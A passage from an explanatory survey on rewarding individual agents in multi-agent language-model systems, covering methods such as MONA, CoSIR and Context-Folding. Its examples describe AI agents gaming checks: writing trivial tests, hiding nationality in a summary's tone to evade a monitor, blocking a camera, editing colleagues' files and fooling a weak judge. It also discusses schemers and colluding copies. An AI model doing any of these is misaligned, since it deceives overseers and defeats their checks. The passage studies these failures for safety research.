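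That explanation is incomplete, because the agents can't choose their tasks. A bonus that depends only on the task is a baseline of the kind that Ben-Gal and Tong analysed, and it leaves the average update unchanged. It does add noise here, because MAPPA compares scores across the whole batch. A coach that is generous on regression tasks makes most actions on them look better than average and most actions on classification tasks look worse. But a lasting pull towards regression would need something more, such as a larger gap between the coach's scores for good and bad work on regression tasks. Those tasks would then have more influence on training, like the easy questions in the earlier example of correct rankings with exaggerated rewards. Li, Ren and Yan report the average scores but not how far the scores for good and bad work differ.

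Some of the gap may also be deserved, because the team succeeded more often on regression and an accurate coach would have scored that work higher. The pattern doesn't hold for every agent, since the Analyst's gap shrank from 1.80 to 0.77. The fall in classification success is two attempts out of 16. The drift is a credible warning about judges, but its cause has not been established.

A coach that scores each action in isolation cannot detect such a pattern. Li, Ren and Yan suggest giving it the training history so that it could identify and correct a tendency to score one type of task more generously, but they have not tested this.

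### Rewards for the information a message conveys

A fixed check avoids such preferences, but it works only for subtasks whose value a program can calculate. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate the value of a message. A team of two to four agents has to choose among four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so they have to talk.

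The program considers every complete table that fits what an agent has seen or heard and works out in what fraction of them each option wins. This gives the probability P that a perfect reasoner in the agent's position would assign to the correct option. The team's surprisal adds up how far everyone is from certainty:

team surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

A message's reward is the amount by which it lowers this sum. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each one's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message earns 2 bits. Repeating something everyone knows earns nothing, and a small amount is deducted for each statement. An invented rating is penalized even if it happens to point to the right option.

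Truthful statements never earn a negative information reward, because a true rating can mislead temporarily. For example, if the best option is weak on one attribute, a listener who hears that rating first will think less of the option. In principle this leaves a small loophole, since an agent can give the misleading rating first without penalty and then earn more for the ratings that correct the listener's impression.

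A question earns what a truthful reply would be worth, whether or not anyone replies. The agents also answer privately, and the reward for that is

P(chosen option | what the agent knows) + fraction of totals calculated correctly

An agent that picks an option with a 50% chance of being best and gets three of the four totals right receives 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. An agent can receive full credit for sound reasoning even if its choice turns out wrong because a teammate withheld the decisive rating.

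These rewards cover the kind of help that Jha and colleagues' agents stopped giving when each was rewarded only for its own list. They are also less local than a check on a single report, because the value of a message depends on what the teammates already know.

Chen, Lin and colleagues compared this method, CoSIR, with training on the final team outcome in the same environment, from the same starting models. They then tested both on seven collaboration tasks that neither version had trained on. These are the average scores across the seven:

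| Model | Before training | Trained on the team outcome | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR scored higher than the shared-reward version in 19 of the 21 model-task pairings, though many of the differences on single tasks are small compared with the variation between runs. This is much better evidence for separate scores than MAPPA provides, because both versions had the same practice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding messages, since CoSIR also grades the private answers and the arithmetic.

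The agents' behavior changed less than one might expect from the scores. In conversations from three of the tasks that were labeled for failures, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of cases, down from 26.3%, and the rate of withheld information was almost unchanged (18.5% before and 18.7% after).

CoSIR works because the program has access to the whole table and can list every possibility, which is impossible for a web search. Chen, Lin and colleagues hope that the habits carry over from the toy task, and their results suggest that some do, but scoring messages directly in open-ended work would require another way to value information.

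### A different check for each role

When the roles are fixed, a developer can write a check for each one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, did this for several kinds of two-agent team. In the coding team, one agent writes a program while the other writes tests for it, and they revise their work until the two agree. Each agent's reward is

r = α × team + local

The team part is the share of the dataset's own tests that the program passes. The paper's main text bases the tester's local reward on whether a correct reference program passes the tester's tests. On its own, that reward would favour trivial tests. In the appendix's stricter version, 80% of the tester's local score depends on catching bugs planted in correct code.

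The coder's local score in the appendix shows how easily such a check can go wrong. It gives 10% for code that compiles, 10% for code that runs without crashing and 80% for still passing the tests the previous version passed. If the previous version passed none, the coder gets the full 80%. A first attempt that compiles and runs but fails every test therefore gets a perfect local score, so only the team part of the reward gives the coder a reason to solve the problem.

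Frequent scores reduce the computation needed for training. At each turn, an agent writes four candidates from the same starting point. The training procedure compares their rewards immediately and continues from the best one, whereas C3 has to run the team to the end from every alternative. In the mathematics version, the team part of the reward is added only on the final turn, so until then the procedure chooses among candidates by their local scores alone.

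On a grid path-finding task, a single untrained Qwen3-1.7B model succeeded 5% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues trained two agents separately with the same role-specific rewards and then paired them, success rose to 16%. Agents that trained together reached 96%, so a sensible reward for each role was not enough without practice alongside the other agent. Success fell to 6% when the researchers swapped the two trained models between roles, so each had learned a distinct job. The ablation study doesn't vary the mix of team and local reward, though, so it doesn't show how much the local part contributed to the 96%.

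### Matching a teacher's sub-answers

A developer who can't write code to check a subtask's answers may be able to compare them with a stronger model's answers instead. Karabiyik (2026) tried this in *When Does Specialist RL Help a Small-Model Multi-Agent Pipeline?*, a Stanford student project, with a team of small models that answers questions about long documents. A much larger teacher model answered each subtask, and a specialist received a higher reward the closer its answer was to the teacher's. The reward measured closeness by relative error for numbers, shared words for short phrases and similarity of meaning for longer reasoning.

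Karabiyik first trained only the extractor, the agent that pulls facts out of the document. Accuracy on FinanceBench, a test about company filings, rose from 46% to 56%, or five more right answers out of 50. On QASPER, which covers scientific papers, a word-overlap score rose from 34.0 to 39.8. The QASPER gain appeared only with a graded reward. An earlier version of the reward gave 1 for enough overlap and 0 otherwise, so most attempts at a question got the same score, leaving no advantages to learn from.

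On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about patient records, the extractor's average reward rose from about 0.39 to 0.53 while the team's accuracy fell from 66% to 57%. Karabiyik attributes the drop to the synthesizer, the agent that writes the final answer, which had learned to read the old extractor's style and had not been trained since. Retraining it on the new extractor's output raised accuracy to 63%, and a larger round of retraining raised it to 67%.

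The explanation also fits the finding that the new extractor did better than the old one, 74% against 70%, when a much larger model replaced the orchestrator and synthesizer. But the recovered score of 67% is only one question better than the original team's, and Karabiyik reports no run in which the synthesizer gets the same extra training with the old extractor, so the improved extractor may have contributed nothing to the recovery.

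Karabiyik also trained all the agents together on FinanceBench. The team scored 42% with separate credit, 38% with shared credit and 46% with no reinforcement learning. On 50 questions, those are 21, 19 and 23 right answers, and the first two are too close to rank the two kinds of credit.

### Blending the two rewards

Few developers rely on a local score alone. A common compromise is a weighted average:

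r = a × local + (1 − a) × team

At a = 0 this is the shared reward, and at a = 1 the instance earns only its local score. Take the thorough and terse reports from the discussion of LEAD-RL's gate, after which the team succeeds 40% and 60% of the time, and suppose a judge scores them 0.8 and 0.5. The local score favours thorough reports by 0.3 and the team score favours terse ones by 0.2. The blend sides with the team only if

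a < 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4

At a = 0.5, thorough reports average 0.60 and terse ones 0.55, so training favours thorough reports, which are the wrong kind. At a = 0.2, thorough reports average 0.48 and terse ones 0.58, so training favours terse reports. The safe range for a depends on how large the judge's error is and how much the report matters to the team, and a developer generally knows neither.

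A larger a reduces noise from teammates. At a = 0.5, the team score contributes a quarter as much variance to the reward as it does at a = 0. But its useful signal halves, so a larger a helps only if raising the local score tends to raise the team score.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI met this trade-off when it trained five agents to play the video game Dota 2 as a team. A setting called "team spirit" mixed each agent's own reward with the average across the five. If one agent earned 5 points and the others nothing, the average was 1, so a team spirit of 0.3 gave the earner 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and each teammate 0.3. At 0.8, the earner got 1.8 and each teammate 0.8. The total was always 5, so the setting changed only how the reward was divided among the agents.

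A low value early in training made the updates less noisy while the agents learned basic skills. In the second of its two big training runs, OpenAI started at 0.3 and began raising the value to 0.8 on day 13. It planned to raise it further to 1.0, but the agents matched the first run's skill before then. The developers changed such settings when progress stalled, and they describe the schedule as far from optimised.

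Current language-model teams use a wide range of weights. The table converts these weights to the formula above, so a higher number means more weight on the local part. For Hong and colleagues' search subagent, the table leaves out the fixed 0.1 for valid formatting.

| System | Weight on the local part |
|---|---|
| Dota 2 agents, second run | 0.7, later 0.2, with 0 planned |
| Hong and colleagues' search subagent | 0.56 |
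| Zhao and colleagues, main text | 0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, appendix | 0.3 for mathematics, 0.4 for Sudoku, 0.5 for path-finding, 0.6 for the puzzle game Sokoban |

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 "without further tuning" in the main text, which is an even split, but their appendix lists a different fixed weight for nearly every task. The weights in the table are also only a rough guide to how much each score affects training. Training depends on differences in score between attempts, so a local score that hardly varies has little effect even at a weight of 0.5.

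Developers still mostly set such weights by hand. Zhang notes that other areas of machine learning have automatic methods for balancing several training signals, but found none adapted to teams of language models. Zhang also notes that methods with many added rewards tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than simpler methods do, but offers this only as a hypothesis because the methods use different tests. One possible reason is that every extra score gives the agents something else to game.

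## Using a local reward to limit what an instance optimises

A developer can deliberately choose a local reward that doesn't track the team's score, a mismatch treated so far as a defect. An instance whose reward doesn't depend on the final result has no incentive to slant a report or rewrite another instance's file to improve that result. To get this effect, the developer sets a reward boundary, a limit on which consequences of an instance's actions can affect its reward.

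The most developed version of the idea concerns a single agent acting over time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) aims to prevent reward hacks that require at least two steps. For example, an agent might write an easy test and then write poor code that passes it. A person reviewing each step may see nothing wrong, so the aim is to remove the incentive for such plans without having to detect them.

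### Training on one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. At step i, it trains the agent to maximise the expected value of

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops every term after the first and adds an overseer's approval:

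r_i + approval_i

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but must give the estimate before seeing what happens. Each step of a long plan can earn approval if the plan makes sense to the overseer. If a plan works for reasons the overseer doesn't see, its early steps earn nothing extra, because the eventual outcome doesn't change their reward.

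Farquhar and colleagues analyse this with a diagram whose arrows run from the agent's action to later states and rewards. The agent has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state. Under MONA, they reach only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving.

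### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two that used a language model, both methods had the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training used later rewards to train earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. That score counted a tenth as much as the code score, which was mainly the share of the model's own tests that the code passed. Suppose the grader gives full marks to both a demanding set of tests and a trivial set, and the code passes 60% of the demanding tests and all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the demanding tests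 and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the trivial ones, while MONA credits it with 0.1 for either set.

Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training taught the model to write overly simple tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models had lower measured scores but wrote better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.

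In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

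0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA models scored about that. The ordinarily trained models scored higher and rarely triggered the monitor, because their summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality through tone. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, one summary described the same finances more doubtfully. When only the nationality on the applications changed, the ordinary models' scores fell sharply and the MONA models' scores didn't.

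The third setting is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates of each behaviour from the original project's released data. Ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA produced the hack 0.0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

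### What the shorter view costs

The 99.9% figure depended on an excellent approval signal, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, using one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking. The best version showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may be due more to short training than to a poor approval signal. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it, since an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to hack it.

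The method can still work when the approval is poor. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the grid, the agent that looked only one step ahead became less reliable. Even with large errors, though, they found a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. Longer horizons generally improved performance but also increased hacking.

MONA also provably finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal agent would collect. But the measured reward in the camera grid counts both boxes, so an agent that maximises it blocks the camera, and approval that predicted this reward perfectly would teach the agent to do the same. The overseer has to predict what people would want, which may differ from what the final check rewards.

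MONA also keeps an agent from learning good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, and MONA would be unlikely to discover it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought were too weak to justify the loss. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

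### From time steps to subagents

The loan task resembles a small team. One stage writes a report, and the next makes a decision after reading only that report, much as an orchestrator does. The model learned to slant the report when the decision's reward was applied to it, but not when the report was scored on its own.

If a worker's reward depends only on its own subtask, and the subtask's score doesn't depend on other workers' work, then the worker can't affect its reward by changing another worker's files. It therefore has no incentive to change them, for the same reason that a MONA agent has no incentive to prepare a later hack.

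But a subtask is much longer than a step. A subagent may take a hundred actions before it reports, and if all of them share one score, it can still learn a hack that spans several actions. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but no larger, which for a team means handing out subtasks small enough to judge accurately.

Workers also run in parallel, so one can affect another's work, whereas a later step can't affect an earlier one. If a worker's code uses another worker's module, it might pass its own test by editing that module. This gives it a reason to change work outside its subtask, even though its reward doesn't depend on the team's score. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to run the test against an untouched copy of the module.

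The analogy is weakest on approval. MONA's overseer considers how each action will serve the whole task, while a subtask check tests only whether the work meets the brief. The orchestrator that wrote the brief has to supply the foresight, and in most of these systems it is trained on the final result. The three MONA experiments each trained a single agent, so they don't test this arrangement.

### A worker and its colleague's files

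Suppose a worker always does its subtask and currently also alters a colleague's files in 10% of runs. The team succeeds 80% of the time when the worker alters the files and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The worker's own part passes its check either way.

For the contribution signal, take the version that resamples the worker's behaviour. The baseline is the team's average success over what the worker usually does:

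0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62

The last row of the table deducts 0.2 for leaving the assignment and assumes that the judge always notices.

| Training signal | Subtask only | Subtask and colleague's files | Gain from altering the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Contribution signal | −0.02 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Subtask check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Subtask check with penalty | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

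The contribution signal looks much more local than the shared reward and gives a slightly negative score to a worker that keeps to its assignment. But a worker gains exactly as much from altering the files under either one.

Under the plain subtask check, altering the files doesn't change the worker's reward, so training doesn't push the 10% rate up or down. The penalty does push it down, even if the judge catches only some cases, because altering the files earns no reward that could outweigh the penalty.

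This changes once the reward again includes part of the team's score. Hong and colleagues gave their search subagent 0.4 for a correct final answer. With that weight, altering the files would raise the worker's reward by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on average. A penalty of 0.2 would then discourage it only if the judge caught more than 40% of cases.

None of these figures depends on what the worker did to the files. If the measured success rate is the same, every signal in the table has the same value whether the worker repaired a real bug or weakened a test so that bad work passes.

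### Why a gradient-correct signal sets no boundary

Let q be the probability that the worker alters the files. The system objective is then

0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = 0.6 + 0.2 × q

The team's expected score rises by 0.2 for each unit of q. A gradient-correct signal has, by definition, an average update equal to this slope, so it trains the worker to alter the files more often. A signal that left q unchanged would have an average update of zero, so it would not be gradient-correct. No signal can have both properties when crossing the boundary changes the team's score.

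No choice of baseline avoids this, because subtracting a valid baseline never changes the average update. Ben-Gal and Tong prove this invariance for contributions measured by resampling against any group of other agents, and for the Shapley average over such groups. The same applies to the message-level credit that Chen et al. compute with C3, because that credit comes from the team's final reward.

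Factored rewards and rewards with ranking alignment have the same problem. In this example, both must rank altering the files above leaving them alone.

A real boundary therefore reduces consistency with the system objective, but only for the behaviour it excludes. The local reward can still rank different ways of doing the subtask as the system objective would. If the edit was a genuine repair, the boundary lowers the team's success by up to 20 points unless someone else arranges the repair. The orchestrator could assign it, or it could ask every worker to report faults in files it reads and have a judge reward accurate reports. Either way, people can inspect the decision to make the repair. If nobody asks, the worker gains nothing by mentioning the fault, and in Jha and colleagues' number task, agents readily stopped giving help that earned them nothing.

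The judge also needs enough information to tell a useful report from a useless one, and this gives the worker a way to influence the judge. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo in which an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it, but one who doesn't is worse at predicting the novel's effects. A judge faces much the same problem when it reads a worker's case for leaving its assignment.

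### How the outcome gets back in

A developer can score every worker on its own subtask and still train it on the team's outcome, most directly by basing the local score on downstream results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They kept the training short-sighted but based the approval for each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The summary writer again learned the hack of conveying nationality through tone, and the frozen reader responded to the tone without any training of its own.

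They rank ways of building approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only actions that would help. In the next safest, which may be the best choice in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. Delegating to a better predictor is riskier, because traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning that nobody would want it. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, and actually carrying it out and passing back the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

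C3 is at or near the outcome-dependent end of this range. Optimas reintroduces dependence on the outcome through its reward model. If altered files tended to precede success in the labelled runs, and the model could detect them, it would learn to score them higher.

A judge with access to the reference answer can also let the outcome influence the local reward. LEAD-RL's judge has this access, and MAPPA's coach has it for the last action. This is less serious than a rerun, because the worker's behaviour doesn't affect the reference answer. But if the answer is drug A, the judge may give a higher score to a report that pushes the orchestrator towards drug A. LEAD-RL's rule against crediting unsupported guesses offers some protection. MAPPA's coach is more prone to this problem in mathematics, where it rates how much an action helps the whole system.

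Selection between versions is easier to overlook. Suppose a developer trains workers only on their subtasks but saves several checkpoints and keeps the one with the best team score. If the workers alter files in 10% of runs at one checkpoint and 40% at another, the expected team scores are 0.62 and 0.68, and the developer will tend to keep the second. MAPPA's best-scoring checkpoints and Optimas's validation gate both involve this kind of selection. Picking once from twenty checkpoints influences the workers only weakly compared with thousands of training updates, but repeated selection could have a much stronger effect. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks selecting whole policies, as in population-based training, might produce collusion that training on individual actions would discourage.

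If the orchestrator shares weights with its workers and learns to fix any file that threatens the result, the workers may also pick up that habit, though how much carries over is an empirical question.

Separate weights would close that route but leave another through the briefs. An orchestrator trained on outcomes can learn to write "do whatever is needed to make the final test pass", which brings the colleague's files within the worker's assignment. The worker then follows its brief and receives full reward from the check while doing exactly what the shared reward would have taught it to do. A brief therefore constrains the worker only to the extent that there are limits on what the orchestrator may write in it.

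### Context-Folding's penalty for leaving the subtask

One published system penalises workers for straying from their subtasks. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that can open a "branch" to handle a subtask. The branch gets a detailed prompt, does its work and returns a message, which is all that the main thread keeps from the branch. The same model runs the main thread and the branches, so a branch works much like a subagent with shared weights.

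Sun and colleagues introduced the penalty to keep branches focused. Branches often finished their subtask and then carried on with later work instead of returning. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, reads the branch's prompt and returned message and judges whether it went outside its subtask. If so, every token in the branch gets a penalty of 0.2. The advantage for each token is

A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

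R is 1 if the whole run succeeds and 0 if it fails, Q is the penalty, and "clip" keeps R + Q between 0 and 1. When half of the runs succeed, a focused branch in a successful run gets +1 and a straying one gets (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.6. In a failed run, the straying branch's R + Q is −0.2, which clipping raises to 0, so the penalty has no effect and both branches get −1.

The penalty is therefore a deduction from the team's reward, and it applies only when the team succeeds. Applied to the colleague's files, with a judge that always notices, the average rewards before subtracting the mean are:

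- for keeping to the subtask, 0.6 × 1 = 0.60
- for altering the files as well, 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Altering the files still earns more reward. Without the clipping, the second figure would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60, equal to the first. The judge would also miss some cases, because it reads only the prompt and the returned message. A branch that edits a file without reporting it would probably go unpenalised, so training could favour not reporting edits.

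Even so, branches stayed in scope more often after training:

| Version | In scope, web research | In scope, software repair | Score, web research | Score, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 47.3% | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Trained on the outcome alone | 76.2% | 41.9% | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Trained with the penalties | 89.5% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The branches stayed on task more, and the team's score was also eight tasks higher on each benchmark than with outcome training alone. But Sun and colleagues added the penalty for leaving the task together with two others, which discouraged failed tool calls and heavy work in the main thread. Either of those could also have changed how the model used its branches. The results support using such penalties to keep branches on task. They don't show how a branch behaves in the case where a boundary matters most,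 when leaving its task would clearly help the team.

### Limited rewards and limited aims

Even a perfect boundary limits only what an instance is rewarded for. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only near-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself cares only about those results. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition, but it doesn't have to.

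The essay imagines a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But if the agent expects its earlier self to have reasoned in the same way, it may conclude that pressing goes with a total of 1 − 10 = −9 and refraining goes with 0, and so refrain. Uncertainty about which episode the agent is in can have a similar effect. If the −10 instead fell on every episode after the thousandth, an agent that saw more than a 10% chance that it was already past that point would also refrain.

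Parallel workers running on one model are natural candidates for the first kind of reasoning. Suppose helping a colleague adds 0.1 to a worker's expected penalties and raises the colleague's score by 0.3. If all the copies choose alike, each gains 0.2 by crossing the boundary to help. The commenter who raised the danger of policy selection thinks ordinary training would discourage this in reward-seeking agents if it included similar situations. In this example, a worker that helps is 0.1 worse off whatever its colleague does, so updates based on its own reward would favour not helping.

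A simpler objection is that many aims fit the same training record. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A worker whose subtask passes mostly in runs where the team succeeds could likewise learn to care about the team's success, even though that success was never part of its reward. Training would correct this only in runs where the subtask passed but the team failed, or the reverse.

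Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three broad kinds of motivation that could each produce the behaviour training selects for most strongly. An AI might seek influence over the deployed system's behaviour, or something closely tied to gaining that influence, such as reward. It might be a schemer, which wants the influence for some further purpose. Or it might have a mixture of other motives that together produce the same behaviour. A narrow reward doesn't by itself show which of these a worker has. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that an ambitious goal could arise by chance, perhaps because someone gives the AI an unusually ambitious task, and might need to arise only once.

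Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this objection. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step hacks, but a model whose developers have given it a certain character may still pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. For example, if earlier training had made a worker eager to see projects succeed, it might edit its colleague's files for that reason alone, and a plain subtask check would not reduce its reward for doing so.

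## Does a higher local score mean a better system?

A developer who scores each subagent on its own subtask assumes that improving the subagents will improve the system. Experiments both support and contradict this assumption, partly because there are several unrelated reasons a local score can rise without helping the system, and fixing one does not fix the others.

### How a local score can rise alone

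The subtask may be badly chosen. *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005) simulated 30 rovers that observe points of interest on a plane. Closer views are worth more, and the team gets credit only for the closest rover's view of each point. One local reward credited each rover for everything it observed, as if it were alone. A rover could then increase its reward by driving to a point where another rover was already parked, which added nothing to the team's total. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reported a similar result in trained agents. Shaped local rewards raised the agents' landmark coverage by 7.5%, but each agent headed for the nearest landmark, several covered the same ones, and the team did worse overall.

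Parts that work separately may also fail when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that extend the same price service without seeing each other's changes. Agent A stores each price in a cache after the first lookup and makes the existing update function clear the stored copy. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. If someone looks up an item that costs 100 and Agent B's function then cuts its price to 80, the next lookup still returns 100 from the cache. Each agent's code passes its own tests, so a local check gives both agents 1, but the team scores 0 because the combined program fails.

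To produce this kind of failure deliberately, Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around real helper functions in Django, a widely used web framework. A script changed how a helper worked while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version, and 105 of 108 runs failed once the two changes were combined. When the model received an accurate message about the finished change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the failure. In 834 runs on pairs of changes that Django's human reviewers had already accepted, only one failed this way. The constructed tasks were designed to conflict, and review had probably removed most conflicts from the accepted changes, so neither set of runs shows how often this failure occurs in ordinary parallel work. *CooperBench* (2026) also uses deliberately overlapping features, and pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on it 25% of the time, about half the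 rate of one agent that wrote both features.

A reward can go stale when other instances change. Suppose a reward model learned to favour reports that open with the key figure, because the orchestrator used to skip the ends of long reports. Once the orchestrator learns to read to the end, workers can still raise their scores by putting the figure first, but the team gains nothing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, call this score staleness. Their method improves the agents' prompts in turn, and each time it returns to an agent, it discards the old scores and compares the candidate prompts again. Optimas re-fits its reward functions for the same reason.

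A subagent can raise its local score by using up a resource the team shares. Say the three subagents in the drug example have 60 searches between them, and a subagent finds the right figure 60% of the time with 10 searches, 90% with 20 and 95% with 40. If the drug A subagent takes 40 instead of 20 and leaves 10 for each of the others, its expected score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the chance that all three figures are right falls from 73% to 34%.

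Finally, a worker can learn to raise its judge's score without improving its work. The drug A subagent might cite six sources for one figure and raise its thoroughness score from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the figure is unchanged. Zhang describes agents that write longer messages when a judge scores messages and make redundant tool calls when successful calls earn reward. If the judge comes from the same model family as the agents, the judge and agents may also drift together until the scores carry little information.

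### Dividing a weak judge's reward among coding agents

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, examines whether the way a judge's reward is divided among a team of agents affects how much they exploit the judge. Three agents discuss a programming problem in a shared chat and submit code. Each is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its own trainable add-on weights. Their instructions describe the chat as private, but the judge, a smaller model called Llama-3.2-3B, reads all of it along with the code and gives a score from 0 to 1 without seeing the unit tests. Training uses only this score, while Park separately runs the unit tests and records the pass rate.

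The measure of exploitation is the monitor's score minus the true pass rate. If the monitor scores failing code at 0.8, the difference is 0.8.

Park compared three ways of dividing the reward. Every agent could receive the monitor's score for the team, or the monitor could grade each agent separately. Under counterfactual credit, an agent received the team's score minus the score after its contribution had been resampled. A single agent working alone served as a baseline. Each version had five training runs of 240 steps, and these are the averages on 50 held-out problems, with standard errors for the gap:

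| Reward | Monitor's score | True pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Separate grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Separate grades left a much wider gap than counterfactual credit, but they did no worse than the shared score, so the experiment doesn't show that grading agents separately causes the exploitation. The monitor was easy to fool. It gave failing code an average score of 0.61 and passing code 0.73. Its explanation for giving 0.8 to code that failed every test included praise for the team's "discussion and peer review".

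The success of counterfactual credit is harder to explain. By Ben-Gal and Tong's baseline argument, it should train a team to raise the monitor's score just as the shared score does, only with less noise. The explanation may be that Park's method, as the paper describes it, multiplies each agent's credit by the team's advantage. If an agent's contribution lowered the monitor's score by 0.2 in a rollout with an advantage of −1, the product is (−0.2) × (−1) = +0.2, and training encourages that contribution. Training would then push the team less strongly toward a high monitor score, which fits its lower score.

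That doesn't explain the higher pass rate, although the pass rates of the counterfactual and shared-score teams differ by only about one and a half standard errors. Park also reports that the effect grows with training, but the difference between the gaps for separate grades and counterfactual credit rose only from 0.21 at step 120 to 0.22 at step 240. The project gives us reason to distrust a weak judge under any of these rules, but it is weaker evidence that counterfactual credit would correct for one.

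### Two doors and one key

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) describes a task that involves no judge. Two agents move around a small grid, where each has its own locked door but they share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors are open. An agent that keeps the key after using it ends with 0.5 and its partner gets nothing, but if it drops the key, both agents can end with 1.5. Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift because neither agent can tell whether the other has held the key and dropped it.

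Agents trained with each of nine learning algorithms, including several designed to divide credit within a team, ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With three of the algorithms, agents still learned to open individual doors, so they got better at the local task while getting worse at the joint one. In a follow-up with four of the algorithms, telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

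Giving each agent a record of its own last action helped. Agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method then learned to share the key far more often than chance. The three more elaborate algorithms in that test still failed, including COMA, a well-known counterfactual-credit method. Even the successful agents varied a lot between runs. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation with a correction term that accounts for changes in the other agent's behaviour, and a version that used only the agent's own policy was the steadiest.

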